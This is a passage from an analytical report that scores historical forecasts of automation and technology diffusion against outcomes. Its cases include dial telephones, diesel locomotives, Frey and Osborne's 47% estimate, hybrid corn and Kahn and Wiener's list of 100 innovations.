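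The forecast was right about hand compositors. It probably also held for ten years for linotype operators, since in the 1959 edition the bureau still predicted only that photographic typesetting would "limit the growth" of composing-room jobs. But the bureau wrote in 1949 that it emphasized long-run trends because its readers were choosing a lifetime occupation. A linotype operator who was 20 when the first edition came out was 57 when the occupation dropped out of the book, so whether the advice was good depended on how many years of work the reader had left.

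The bureau could foresee in 1949 that machines would replace hand-setting because print shops already had those machines. It could not have foreseen that authors and customers would one day set their own type on personal computers instead of having print shops do it. The bureau's error was about what machines would be able to do, whereas the robot forecasters of 1983 knew what their machines could do but misjudged how buyers would behave.

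The rest of the *Handbook* is hard to score, partly because of its vocabulary. In the 1974–75 edition the bureau divided falling employment into five grades, from "little or no change" up to a "very rapid" decline of 40% or more. Two years later it replaced them all with one word, "decline", which in the 1998–99 edition covered any fall of 1% or more. The text of these later editions therefore gives the direction of the change but not its speed, which is needed to judge claims that automation would be gradual.

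Of the 209 occupational reports in the 1949 edition of the Occupational Outlook Handbook, 79 had no counterpart in the 1998–99 edition. Most of those covered work in foundries, forge and machine shops, printing plants, and fur and furniture factories. The 79 reports can't be read as a count of occupations lost to machines, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics also merged occupations and dropped others after budget cuts in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

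### Frey and Osborne's 47%

According to Elon University, the writer Jeremy Rifkin warned in the 1990s that as many as 90 million jobs, in a labor force of 124 million, were "potentially vulnerable" to automation. His list of occupations "destined for virtual extinction" included bank tellers, telephone operators, wholesalers, librarians and middle managers. *The Future of Employment*, published in September 2013 by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, gave a more careful estimate, that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation.

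Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. A statistical model then learned how those labels related to nine traits of each job, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model gave each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable, and "high risk" meant a probability above 70%. The 47% is the share of workers in high-risk occupations. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear.

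In "The Future of Employment" (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation and could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two". That forecast counts as gradual under this report's ten-year threshold, though newspapers often reported it as an imminent threat. By September 2023, a decade later, the United States had about 20 million more jobs than in 2013.

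Employment has grown in some of the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk and fallen in others. They gave bank tellers a 98% probability of automation, and the number of tellers fell 37% from 2011 to 2023. The number of cashiers, at 97%, held steady at about 3.3 million from 2013 to 2023. Accountants and auditors, at 94%, rose from about 1.1 million to 1.4 million, and heavy-truck drivers, at 79%, rose from about 1.6 million to 2 million. These employment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers.

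Growth in an occupation doesn't show that the model was wrong about what machines could do. Self-checkout lanes existed in 2013, but most supermarkets still employed cashiers. The technology to replace truck drivers, however, wasn't ready in 2023, so that delay was partly technical. Employment figures can't distinguish slow adoption from unready technology, and they can test a claim about what is possible only if we assume that employers adopt whatever becomes possible.

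Another objection is that Frey and Osborne assessed whole occupations, even though people with the same job title do different tasks. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn repeated the exercise for the OECD, using survey data on the tasks that individual workers performed. They put the share of American jobs at high risk at 9%. Both figures describe what machines might be able to do, so the fivefold gap between them is a disagreement about capability. Neither study estimates how fast employers would replace people.

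## What the cases have in common and where they differ

AT&T made two more predictions about dial telephones that can now be checked. In April 1920 Bell Telephone News (1920), a company magazine, quoted AT&T's president, H. B. Thayer, as saying that Bell companies in large cities would buy automatic switchboards only to handle growth and replace worn-out equipment. He said the system would change by "easy evolution", with "proportionately small increases" in the number of operators. His prediction of gradual change held. The number of Bell's own telephones rose from 7.7 million at the end of 1919 to about 14 million at the end of 1928, while the number of operators in the whole industry rose only from about 178,000 in 1920 to between 182,000 and 190,000 in 1930, depending on the count.

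On November 8, 1929, an AT&T vice president, Bancroft Gherardi, predicted that more than half of Bell telephones would be on dial by 1934 (Bell Laboratories Record, 1929). The share reached half in about 1936. The forecast was reasonable when he made it. Time's *A. T. & T* gives 1,496,000 automatic telephones at the end of 1925, or 12% of Bell's total, and the share was 32% in 1930. A logistic curve through those two points reaches half at the end of 1933. But Gherardi spoke ten days after the stock market crash, and he also expected 18.5 million Bell telephones by 1933. In 1932 the whole country had 17.4 million, including those of other companies. AT&T installed dial largely to serve growth, so it had much less reason to install it once growth ended.

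### The predictions together

The table combines these two predictions with the earlier ones that have a verdict. "First use" covers claims about the delay before a machine was first used, and "pace" covers claims about how far or how fast it would spread. "Vague" means the forecaster gave no date or number of years. The error is the predicted year minus the actual year, and "so far" marks events that have not happened.

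The table leaves out unresolved claims, conditional forecasts, and forecasts for less than a year ahead. It also leaves out claims whose verdict depends on one word, such as Duncan Fraser's 1944 prediction that no type of locomotive would "dominate".

| Year | Forecast | About | Claim | Verdict | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Dickerman: the diesel's possibilities are already known | Capability | Gradual, vague | Too slow | |
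| 1950 | Shirley: operatorless elevators impractical in busy offices | Capability | Gradual, vague | Too slow | |
| 1960 | Simon: machines able to do every job in a company well before 1985 | Capability | Gradual | Too fast | −41 so far |
| 1960 | Simon: machines match human problem-solving within ten years | Capability | Fast | Too fast | Decades |
| 2016 | Musk: a Tesla drives itself across the country in 2017 | Capability | Fast | Too fast | −9 so far |
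| 2016 | Shladover: level-four cars within about ten years | Capability | Fast | Right | |
| 1936 | Bernstein: Manhattan keeps elevator operators "for years to come" | First use | Gradual, vague | Not refuted | |
| 2012 | Brin: the public rides in self-driving cars by 2017 | First use | Fast | Too fast | −3 |
| 2016 | Fields: Ford's driverless car in service in 2021 | First use | Fast | Too fast | −5 so far |
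| 2017 | General Motors: robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | First use | Fast | Too fast | −3 |
| 2018 | Brooks: no flexible driverless taxi service in a major US city before 2032 | First use | Gradual | Too slow | +8 |
| 1920 | AT&T: dial spreads by "easy evolution" | Pace | Gradual, vague | Not refuted | |
| 1929 | Gherardi: over half of Bell telephones on dial by 1934 | Pace | Fast | Too fast | −2 |
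| 1930 | Vauclain: steam dominant until at least 1980 | Pace | Gradual | Too slow | +28 |
| 1937 | Baldwin's sales director: diesels no more common than electrics | Pace | Gradual, vague | Too slow | |
| 1938 | Dickerman: steam remains the principal power | Pace | Gradual, vague | Not refuted | |
| 1940 | Sullivan: telephones fully mechanized "in a few years" | Pace | Fast, vague | Too fast | −10 to −33 |
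| 1945 | Ennis: "an expanding role" for steam | Pace | Gradual, vague | Too slow | |
| 1947 | International Harvester: a market for 7,113 cotton pickers | Pace | Gradual, vague | Too slow | |
| c. 1952 | Farm experts: machines can pick 10% of Arkansas cotton by 1955 | Pace | Gradual | Too slow | +1 |
| 1966 | National commission: no sharp break in technical progress for a decade | Pace | Gradual | Right | |
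| c. 1970 | Banking experts: a "checkless" society in ten years | Pace | Gradual | Too fast | −46 so far |
| c. 1975 | Production engineers: whole factories automated by 1985 | Pace | Fast | Too fast | |
| c. 1982 | Ayres and Miller: robots need at least 20 years to replace 1 to 3 million operators | Pace | Gradual | Right | |
| 1983 | Hunt and Hunt: up to 100,000 robots by 1990 | Pace | Gradual | Too fast | −11 |
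| c. 1983 | Five other forecasts: 75,000 to 150,000 robots in 1990 | Pace | Fast | Too fast | −8 to −15 |
| 1994 | Mitchell: the Main Street bank has "disintegrated" | Pace | Fast, vague | Too fast | |
| 2016 | Zimmer: most Lyft rides self-driving by 2021 | Pace | Fast | Too fast | −5 so far |
| 2019 | Musk: a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Pace | Fast | Too fast | −6 so far |
| c. 1935 | Rust: the cotton picker puts 75% of sharecropping labor out of work | Jobs | Fast, vague | Too fast | |
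| 1949 | *Occupational Outlook Handbook*: good prospects for linotype operators | Jobs | Gradual, vague | Not refuted | |
| 1952 | Elevator operators: jobs safe for "many, many years" | Jobs | Gradual, vague | Not refuted | |
| 1958 | Paschell and Willis: little effect on clerks for "several years" | Jobs | Gradual, vague | Not refuted | |
| 1960 | Simon: work shifts toward service and maintenance by 1985 | Jobs | Gradual | Right | |
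| 1961 | Buckingham: Detroit's unemployed never return to car plants | Jobs | Fast, vague | Too fast | |
| 1960s | Official projections: white-collar majority by 1980 | Jobs | Gradual | Right | |
| 1963 | Shortman: New York's elevator operators gone within a decade | Jobs | Fast | Roughly right | |
| 1964 | *The Triple Revolution*: machines need less and less labor | Jobs | Fast, vague | Too fast | |
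| 1973 | New York Times: machines may replace up to 75% of tellers | Jobs | Fast, vague | Too fast | |
| c. 1974 | Daily News: the teller is a "vestige" | Jobs | Fast, vague | Too fast | |
| 1982 | *Handbook*: average growth for typists through the 1980s | Jobs | Gradual | Too slow | |
| c. 1983 | Choate: 10 to 15 million factory workers displaced, many by the late 1980s | Jobs | Fast | Too fast | |
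| c. 1983 | Cetron and O'Toole, *Newsweek*: 800,000 to 1.5 million robot jobs by 1990 | Jobs | Fast | Too fast | |
| 1990 | Christian Science Monitor: no need to worry about tellers | Jobs | Gradual, vague | Not refuted | |
| 2012 | Bureau of Labor Statistics: 1% more tellers by 2020 | Jobs | Gradual | Too slow | |
| 2016 | Bureau of Labor Statistics: 8% fewer tellers by 2026 | Jobs | Gradual | Too slow | |

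The counts are:

| Claim | Right | Not refuted | Too fast | Too slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, dated | 4 | | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Gradual, vague | | 7 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Fast, dated | 2 | | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| Fast, vague | | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

If "not refuted" counts as right, 11 of the 25 gradual claims succeeded (44%), compared with 2 of the 21 fast ones (10%). Without the vague claims, the rates are 4 of 13 (31%) and 2 of 14 (14%). If both kinds were equally reliable, a gap at least this wide in favor of gradual claims would appear by chance about 29% of the time. Counting claims that were off by two years or less as successes would add the Arkansas estimate and Gherardi's forecast, raising the rates to 38% and 21%.

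The direction of the errors depends partly on the definitions, because a forecaster who allows fifty years for a change has far more room to overestimate how long it will take than one who allows three.

Commercial interest also seems to matter, since the steam builders and the car executives both erred in favor of the machines they were selling. According to Steam Giants' *The History of Baldwin Locomotive Works*, Baldwin's own diesel ventures had often failed and it had invested heavily in its steam plant, which may have influenced Vauclain's view. But International Harvester underestimated the market for its own cotton picker, and according to UtahRails' *Alco versus EMD*, some executives at ALCo foresaw the diesel's arrival early enough to have saved the company as a secondary producer.

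### Where gradual claims fail

The gradual claims in the table did best on whether jobs would last and worst on how long automation would take to start. Counting "not refuted" as a success, they succeeded in 6 of 9 cases about jobs, 4 of 11 about the pace of change once it began, and 1 of 5 about capability or first use.

That result reflects who made the claims. People tend to say that a machine won't work just before it does, as Shirley did in the year that operatorless office elevators opened. A cleaner test applies the same forecast, "ten years or more", to every case.

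| Case | Starting delay (years) | From 10% to 90% (years) | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial telephones | 30 | About 30 | Operators rose until about 1950, then fell 88% by 1984 |
| Automatic elevators | 52 | Not measured | Operators fell about 60% from 1950 to 1970 |
| Cash machines | 9 | 20 to 26 | Tellers rose until about 2007, then fell 44% by 2025 |
| Diesel locomotives | 16 or 17 | 11 | Firemen fell 36% and boilermakers 82% from 1947 to 1960 |
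| Cotton pickers | 12, from the 1936 demonstration | 16 | Cotton picked by hand fell by three-quarters from 1949 to 1964 |
| Robotaxis | 11 to 25 | Not yet at 10% | No visible national effect |

The fixed forecast is right about the starting delay in five of the six cases and misses by a year for the cash machine. It is right about the spreading time in all four cases with a measurement, though diesels meet the threshold by only one year. These cases therefore don't show that claims of gradual automation do better on the starting delay than on the spreading time. The delay was longer than the spreading time for diesels, about equal to it for telephones, and shorter for cash machines and cotton pickers.

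If a tenth of workers leave each year, turnover could have accounted for the national job losses in every occupation above except boilermakers, although individual towns and buildings lost most of their jobs at once. Claims that a job would last were less accurate over longer periods. Elevator operators (from 1952), linotype operators (from 1949) and bank tellers (from 1990) all passed the ten-year test, but these occupations later shrank or disappeared.

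An AT&T executive made both kinds of claim in one passage, which Conversable Economist (2020) reproduces from Elizabeth Faulkner Baker's 1964 book. The executive expected that within a few years nearly all telephones would have dials and more customers would dial their own long-distance calls, but that the company would still need about the same number of operators, "perhaps more". But the number of operators fell by more than four-fifths between 1960 and 1984. The executive was right about the machines but assumed that other work would keep replacing the work the machines took over.

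### What caused the delays

| Cause | Strongest in | Weak in | Could a forecaster have seen it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology not ready | Elevators, cotton, self-driving cars | Diesels after 1939 | The obstacle, but not when it would go |
| Interdependence | Telephones, factory robots | Diesels | Yes |
| Small markets | Telephones | Diesels | Yes |
| Long-lived equipment | Elevators, telephones | Diesels | Yes |
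| Customers | Cash machines | Cotton | Yes, but not how long it would last |
| Unions and law | Railroad firemen, robotaxis | Elevators | Often |
| War and depression | Telephones, cotton | Bank tellers | No |

Diesel locomotives faced fewer of these obstacles than any other machine here, and they spread fastest. They had a small number of large buyers, they ran on existing track, and they saved enough money to justify scrapping engines that still worked.

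Forecasters could often see that a technology was not ready, as Bernstein did with elevators in 1936, but predicting when it would be ready was much harder. Trials helped with the timing. AT&T equipped three exchanges in Newark with automatic switches and had operators key in the numbers that callers spoke. Bell Telephone News described the results in 1920, so a reader could have known that the switches worked before the company opened its first big-city dial installations.

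Anyone who listed the tasks around the one being automated could have seen that they depended on one another. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest looking for bottlenecks, where many activities depend on a single task. Their example is store barcode scanners in the 1970s, which also needed computer systems, inventory software, staff training and suppliers who printed the codes. When the Internal Revenue Service computerized tax returns in the 1960s, it had to create a new system of taxpayer identification and move work from branches to central offices. The census showed how many Americans lived in places with tiny telephone exchanges, so small markets were equally visible.

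AT&T said in its 1920 plan that replacing long-lived equipment only as it wore out avoided the "loss and waste" of sudden change. Elevator owners reasoned similarly but did not say so publicly.

Customers' reluctance was visible but hard to measure. Elevator World's *The Same as It Was* says elevator operators stayed partly because they made riders feel secure. By 1963, according to Real Time 1960s, some young women in New York refused to board an empty automatic car and waited for half a dozen other passengers. They feared strangers rather than the machinery, and owners installed television cameras instead of bringing back operators.

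Unions and law affected jobs more than they affected the adoption of machines. The 1937 agreement that kept firemen on diesels was public long before most railroads bought them, so a forecaster could have predicted that firemen would keep their jobs after locomotives no longer had fires to tend. Robotaxi permits are a clearer case of law delaying the machine itself.

The two world wars, which nobody could have allowed for, delayed some machines and sped up others. Christchurch, New Zealand, accepted a tender for an automatic telephone exchange in 1915 but did not switch over until 1929. The newspaper article *Automatic Telephones* attributes the delay first to the war and then to the city's growth, which meant it needed a more elaborate system. In contrast, Huddleston (1986) credits naval work in the Second World War with speeding the development of diesel engines, and Price argues that rising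 wages during and after the First World War were probably the main reason the Bell companies turned to automatic switching.

### Signs that change is about to speed up

The best warning sign in these cases is a large gap between the new machine's share of purchases and its share of the machines in use. Time reported that American railroads had 1,176 locomotives on order on December 1 of one year soon after the war, and only 33 were steam. Diesels therefore made up 97% of orders, but 14% of the fleet in 1947.

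The size of the gap doesn't give the speed. Suppose every buyer chooses the new machine and owners replace a fraction r of all machines each year. The old machine's share then shrinks by a fraction r a year, and its fall from 90% to 10% takes

ln(9)/r ≈ 2.2/r

years. The Henry Ford's *Diesel-Electric Locomotives* says railroads bought 21,000 new locomotives between 1945 and 1955, 95% of them diesel. That is about 5% of the fleet a year, which would imply a spreading time of 44 years. The actual figure was 11, because railroads did not replace steam engines one for one. Between 1951 and 1955, by White's counts, they retired 16,324 steam engines and added 7,549 diesels.

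A forecaster therefore also needs to know whether the savings are large enough for owners to scrap machines that still work. Brown (2017), in *Economic results of diesel electric motive*, found that railroads based their decisions largely on the savings from the relatively few diesels they ran between 1935 and 1946. Those savings were an early sign, available years before the fleet changed. A later sign was the end of steam locomotive production. Huddleston dates the last domestic steam locomotives to 1947 at ALCo and 1949 at Baldwin and Lima, when steam engines still outnumbered diesels.

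Dial telephones showed the same kind of gap but spread much more slowly. In 1925, when only 12% of its telephones were automatic, Bell added 527,000 automatic telephones, equal to about three-quarters of its typical yearly growth in the late 1920s. The gap correctly indicated fast growth over the next five years but was a poor guide to the following three decades, because AT&T kept its manual switchboards until they wore out or towns outgrew them.

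In the mid-1950s, most elevators going into big new buildings could already run without an operator. Operators' jobs then disappeared more than three times as fast in the 1960s as in the 1950s. Self-driving cars have not yet made a similar shift in the wider car market. Waymo's entire fleet of about 3,800 is roughly 0.02% of one year's American new-car sales.

Rising wages are a less reliable sign. They preceded AT&T's change of policy, and Price cites research that attributes the spread of tractors in the 1940s to them. But Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities with tighter labor markets for young women did not get dial service sooner, and pay for picking cotton fell while machines took over the harvest.

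There was no comparably early sign for bank tellers. Their number peaked in about 2007, two years before the number of branches per person did.

### How far the tally can be trusted

The 46 rows provide far fewer than 46 independent pieces of evidence, since five come from executives at two steam builders and eight concern self-driving vehicles. Removing the self-driving forecasts barely changes the success rates for dated claims, which become 4 of 12 for gradual claims and 1 of 7 for fast ones. Removing the five steam forecasts raises the success rate for all gradual claims, including vague ones, from 44% to 50%.

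Leaving out open claims biases the count against gradual forecasts. A prediction that something won't happen before 2032 can fail in 2024 but can't succeed until 2032. Six dated gradual claims from the earlier cases are still open, including Shladover's 2075 date for a car that can drive anywhere and three claims by Brooks. If all six succeed, the rate for dated gradual claims will rise to 10 of 19, or 53%. If all six fail, it will drop to 21%.

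Most of the cases are American, and the United States was unusual in ways that affected the pace of change. CFD's *Diesel locomotives since 1940* attributes the country's quick switch to diesel to long lines with heavy trains, plentiful cheap oil and easy financing. Job losses could also differ between countries. In August 1930 Britain's Postmaster-General told Parliament that no telephonists in London had been discharged because of automatic exchanges, though some had moved to other exchanges (Hansard, 1930). His answer came from the employer and did not cover how many new telephonists the exchanges stopped hiring.

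Newspapers, company magazines and hearings preserved most of these predictions, and they favored people who had something to sell or fear. The official outlooks are a partial exception, because the government published them whether or not they were interesting. But they are only a few of the rows, and their errors on tellers and typists were all predictions of too slow a change.

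## Adoption times and forecast accuracy across many technologies

The cases compared so far are mostly American and mostly famous, so they may not be typical. Economists have measured how long dozens of other technologies took to spread, and a few researchers have checked the accuracy of long lists of old forecasts. In these larger samples, adoption usually took more than ten years, and forecasters more often predicted developments too early than too late.

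### How long technologies take to arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) covers the spread of 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to cell phones and the internet, across 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. It measures the adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The version published in 2010 gives an average of 45.

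Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption dates from the shape of each country's curve. Use of a new technology grows fastest just after it arrives, so a country where use is still climbing steeply probably started late. They assumed that every country's curve has the same shape as the American one and chose the starting date that fitted best. For steam and motor ships, first patented in the United States in 1788, the dates were 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria, so the lags in these countries ranged from 25 to 171 years.

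About a third of the method's 1,278 estimates were unusable, most of them because they implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention.

An adoption lag is also not quite the same as a starting delay, because it includes the years a country waits for a machine already in regular use elsewhere. Arnulf Grübler's *Time for a Change* cites Gerhard Mensch's 1975 analysis of several hundred major innovations, which typically took 15 to 40 years to get from invention to first use anywhere. The six starting delays compared earlier cover a similar but wider range, from 9 to 52 years.

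Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of their estimates. The last column compares how heavily countries use each technology once they have it with how heavily advanced economies use it.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag (years) | Use compared with advanced economies |
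|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Telephones | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 | 57% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

New technologies reached rich countries sooner than developing ones. Fink and colleagues fitted trends in which a technology invented in 1850 took about 32 years to reach a typical advanced economy and 65 years to reach a typical developing one. For a technology invented in 1950, the lags were 16 and 19 years. A forecast that an invention would take at least ten years to arrive would usually have been right, even in a rich country.

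### Use after arrival

A country can adopt a technology and still use it very little. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) measured how long countries took to adopt technologies and how intensively they used them afterward. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average adoption lag was 42 years, and non-Western countries used the technologies about half as intensively as Western ones. Over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in adoption lag but widened in intensity of use.

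Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that technologies don't follow a logistic curve, or S-curve, once the measure includes intensity of use. The curve fits the share of telephones that have dials or the share of farmland planted with a new seed, because a share has a ceiling. It is a poor fit for the number of telephones or the amount of electricity per person, which can keep growing for as long as people find new uses.

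### Hybrid corn

Zvi Griliches did the classic study of a technology that was adopted quickly, hybrid corn. This seed comes from a controlled cross between inbred lines and yields about 15 to 20% more than ordinary corn. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), he fitted logistic curves to its adoption in different parts of the United States. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he explained why the curves differed.

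Much of the delay in adopting hybrid corn came from the supply of seed. Commercial use began in the early 1930s, about 15 years after the breeding method was developed in 1918. A hybrid bred for Iowa did poorly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most. Hybrids reached 10% of the corn acreage in parts of Iowa in 1936, but in parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Southern farmers adopted them later largely because good hybrids for the South didn't begin to appear until the mid-1940s.

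Once farmers could buy suitable seed, they switched to hybrids quickly. On Griliches's scale, a slope of 1 means that hybrids went from 12% to 88% of an area's acreage in four years, and a slope of 0.5 means that this took eight years. The equivalent times from 10% to 90% are 4.4 and 8.8 years. Adoption was fastest around Iowa and slowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta.

Profit explains much of the difference. A 15% gain adds 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels but only 3 on land that yields 20. Griliches also reasoned that farmers notice a large gain sooner than a small one. Even so, almost no farmer planted a whole crop of hybrids on the first try.

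### Electric motors in factories

Electric power took much longer to spread through factories. Steam engines supplied about 80% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1900. The electric share was just over 50% in 1919 (David and Wright 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*) and about 78% in 1929 (Devine 1983), 45 years after the first factory used a motor. A logistic curve through the 1919 and 1929 shares has a spreading time of about 35 years, roughly the same as for the dial telephone.

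Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrifying. Their plants were built around steam or water power, with long overhead shafts and belts that drove the machines, and many still worked well. Early buyers often added motors to this equipment, each turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. The large savings came from putting a separate motor on each machine. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, on one floor of a lighter building, and change one department without stopping the others. Getting these savings usually meant building a new factory. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper in real terms until after about 1914, when large regional power stations replaced many small ones.

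The effect on labor then arrived quickly. Output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.5% a year between 1899 and 1914, and by 5.1% a year between 1919 and 1929. At the second rate, a factory needs about 40% less labor for the same output after ten years. David and Wright credit part of this surge to the end of mass immigration, which raised wages and led employers to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. Electrification also contributed, and the surge began about 35 years after the first factory installed an electric motor. A forecaster watching the first three decades would have seen slow adoption and small effects.

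### Why some took years and others decades

The largest collection of adoption times is in Grübler's (1995) earlier version of *Time for a Change*, which covers 265 changes in the United States, including social ones such as the spread of literacy. The average time to spread from 10% to 90% was between 40 and 60 years, but a few very slow changes raise that average, and the most common range was 15 to 30 years. The four machines measured earlier took between 11 and about 30 years, somewhat less than the average.

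The next table puts some of Grübler's figures beside those for corn and electric motors.

| Change in the United States | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Hybrid corn, in areas with a slope of 1 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid corn, in areas with a slope of 0.5 | 8.8 |
| Cars replacing horses | 12 |
| Catalytic converters on cars | 12 |
| Diesel and electric locomotives replacing steam | 12 |
| Canal network | 31 |
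| Electric motors in factories | About 35 |
| Railway network | 55 |
| Surfaced roads | 64 |
| Electric-arc steelmaking | Nearly 70 |

Hybrid corn spread fastest partly because farmers buy seed every year, so they could switch without scrapping anything. Vehicles wear out in a decade or two, and new ones can run on existing roads or rails, which probably explains why cars, catalytic converters and diesels all took 12 years. Canals, railways and roads were among the slowest because someone had to build them mile by mile. Cars could at first use roads made for horses, but the network of surfaced roads took five times as long to spread as cars took to replace horses.

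Adoption times for industrial equipment vary widely, from under 20 years to nearly 70 in steelmaking alone, by Grübler's figures. A widely used measure, the share of firms that have adopted a technology, makes such equipment seem to spread faster than it does, because a firm counts as an adopter as soon as it buys its first machine. Edwin Mansfield used this measure in a 1961 study of twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railroads, most of which required firms to buy expensive equipment. He found that it took five to ten years on average, and often longer, for half the firms in an industry to start using an important innovation. On a logistic curve, going from 1% to 50% takes about as long as going from 10% to 90%, so the spread from 10% to 90% of firms would take a decade or less. Counted by firms, the Central of New Jersey would be a diesel railroad from 1925, two decades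 before diesels made up a tenth of American locomotives.

### Is adoption speeding up?

There is good evidence that technologies now reach new countries faster. Comin and Hobijn found that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country fell by 4.3 years for each decade later it was invented. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. They acknowledge that it can't continue indefinitely. If the lag was about a century for the steamship, it would reach zero for technologies invented around 2020.

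Recent figures exaggerate how much adoption lags have shortened. If lags had always been spread evenly between 0 and 60 years, data ending in 2023 would show an average lag of 30 years for inventions of 1900. The average for inventions of 2009 would be only 7 years, because countries with lags of more than 14 years would still be missing from the data. Grübler similarly argues that spreading times seem to shorten toward the present partly because researchers can only document recent changes that are already complete.

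This problem can't explain the whole decline. Basic oxygen steelmaking, for example, dates from 1950, and Fink and colleagues put its average lag at 14 years. A country that took 50 years to adopt it would have shown up in the data.

The choice of starting date matters as much. Fink and colleagues start the clock for electric cars at a 1973 prototype and for 4G at its commercial launch in 2009. Their average lag for 4G would be 38 years instead of two if they started at the invention of the cell phone in 1973. The only inventions in their sample dated after 1990 are 2G, 3G and 4G, three generations of one technology, so the apparent sharp acceleration after 1990 depends entirely on mobile networks. Their data for these networks count the people living within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

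Popular charts of household adoption have the same flaws and some of their own. They usually compare curves for the telephone, the car, the television and the smartphone, and the later curves look steeper. But the chart maker may start one curve at the product's invention, another at its launch and a third in the first year with figures, when many households already own the product. Two products with the same spreading time of 20 years can then look very different, because a curve that starts at 1% takes 21 years to reach half of households, while one that starts at 10% takes 10.

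These charts also consist almost entirely of consumer products. The sociologist Everett Rogers, quoted by The Innovation Show, pointed out that cell phones and video recorders took only a few years to become widespread in the United States, while seat belts took decades. Seat belts are a consumer product too, so the speed of adoption can't depend only on whether the users are households or firms. A household can buy a phone and use it the same day, but people had to change a habit to use seat belts, and factory owners had to change their buildings to get the most from electric motors. Faster sales of phones are therefore weak evidence that employers will reorganize work faster.

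There is little evidence that technologies have come to spread faster within a single country. Catalytic converters took 12 years to spread through the American car fleet, as long as cars had taken to replace horses about half a century earlier. Grübler suggests that the overall pace of change could rise even if no single technology spreads faster, because more technologies are spreading at once.

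### Scoring a list of a hundred forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organization, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" in the last third of the century. The list is useful because Kahn and Wiener fixed the wording and the deadline in advance and included many obscure items that nobody would otherwise remember.

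*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reported that a panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts on the list to be good and timely. Albright's figures show that at least 55 of the 100 innovations did not occur in the twentieth century. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields, and accuracy varied widely among them. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, far more than in any other field.

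In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay wrote that anyone who extended the past pace of change in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living would have expected far more change than happened. Electronics was the only area where they would have expected too little. Some of the failed predictions were technically possible, such as automated grocery stores, which Kay thought people didn't want.

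Andrew Odlyzko's *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* uses other examples to reach a similar judgment, that forecasts are generally too optimistic. Exceptions include mobile phones and computers, whose success surprised even some of the people who made them.

The list's score also can't show whether a forecaster expected change too late. A forecast that something will happen by 2000 is right whether it happens in 1970 or 1999, and wrong only if it happens later or never. The 80% score for computers is therefore compatible with Kay's remark that people underestimated electronics, because Kahn and Wiener could be right about what would exist by 2000 and still have expected it to arrive later than it did. Rodney Brooks's "no earlier than" predictions about driverless cars have the opposite flaw, because they can't show whether he expected change too early.

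The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, reviewed the list and Albright's scoring, and described the list as perhaps the easiest part of the book to evaluate. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked there, later surveyed other long-range forecasting exercises in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He concluded that they offered few lessons because forecasters had often worded their predictions too vaguely to judge, had seldom given probabilities, and usually lacked a simple rule of thumb for comparison.

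### Failures and jobs

Nearly all the adoption studies leave out technologies that failed. Grübler writes that a realistic history of innovation would consist mostly of "non-starters". In the nineteenth century, inventors registered more than 1,000 American patents for devices to stop sparks from wood-burning locomotives setting fire to houses and forests. None solved the problem, which ended only when railroads stopped using steam. The geographer Torsten Hägerstrand, in the preface to Nakicenovic and Grübler (1991), *Diffusion of Technologies and Social Behavior*, suggested studying the "mortality of inventions" as well as their spread.

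Leaving out inventions that never spread makes gradual claims look less accurate than they are. Suppose inventors produce 100 promising machines, ten of them spread widely, and three of those ten do so within ten years. Someone who says "this will take ten years or more" about every machine is right about seven of the ten that spread (70%), but about 97% of all 100. The 97% figure isn't much use to a worker who loses a job to one of the three fast-spreading machines. It also overstates the accuracy of the forecasts people make, because nobody forecasts the spread of most inventions.

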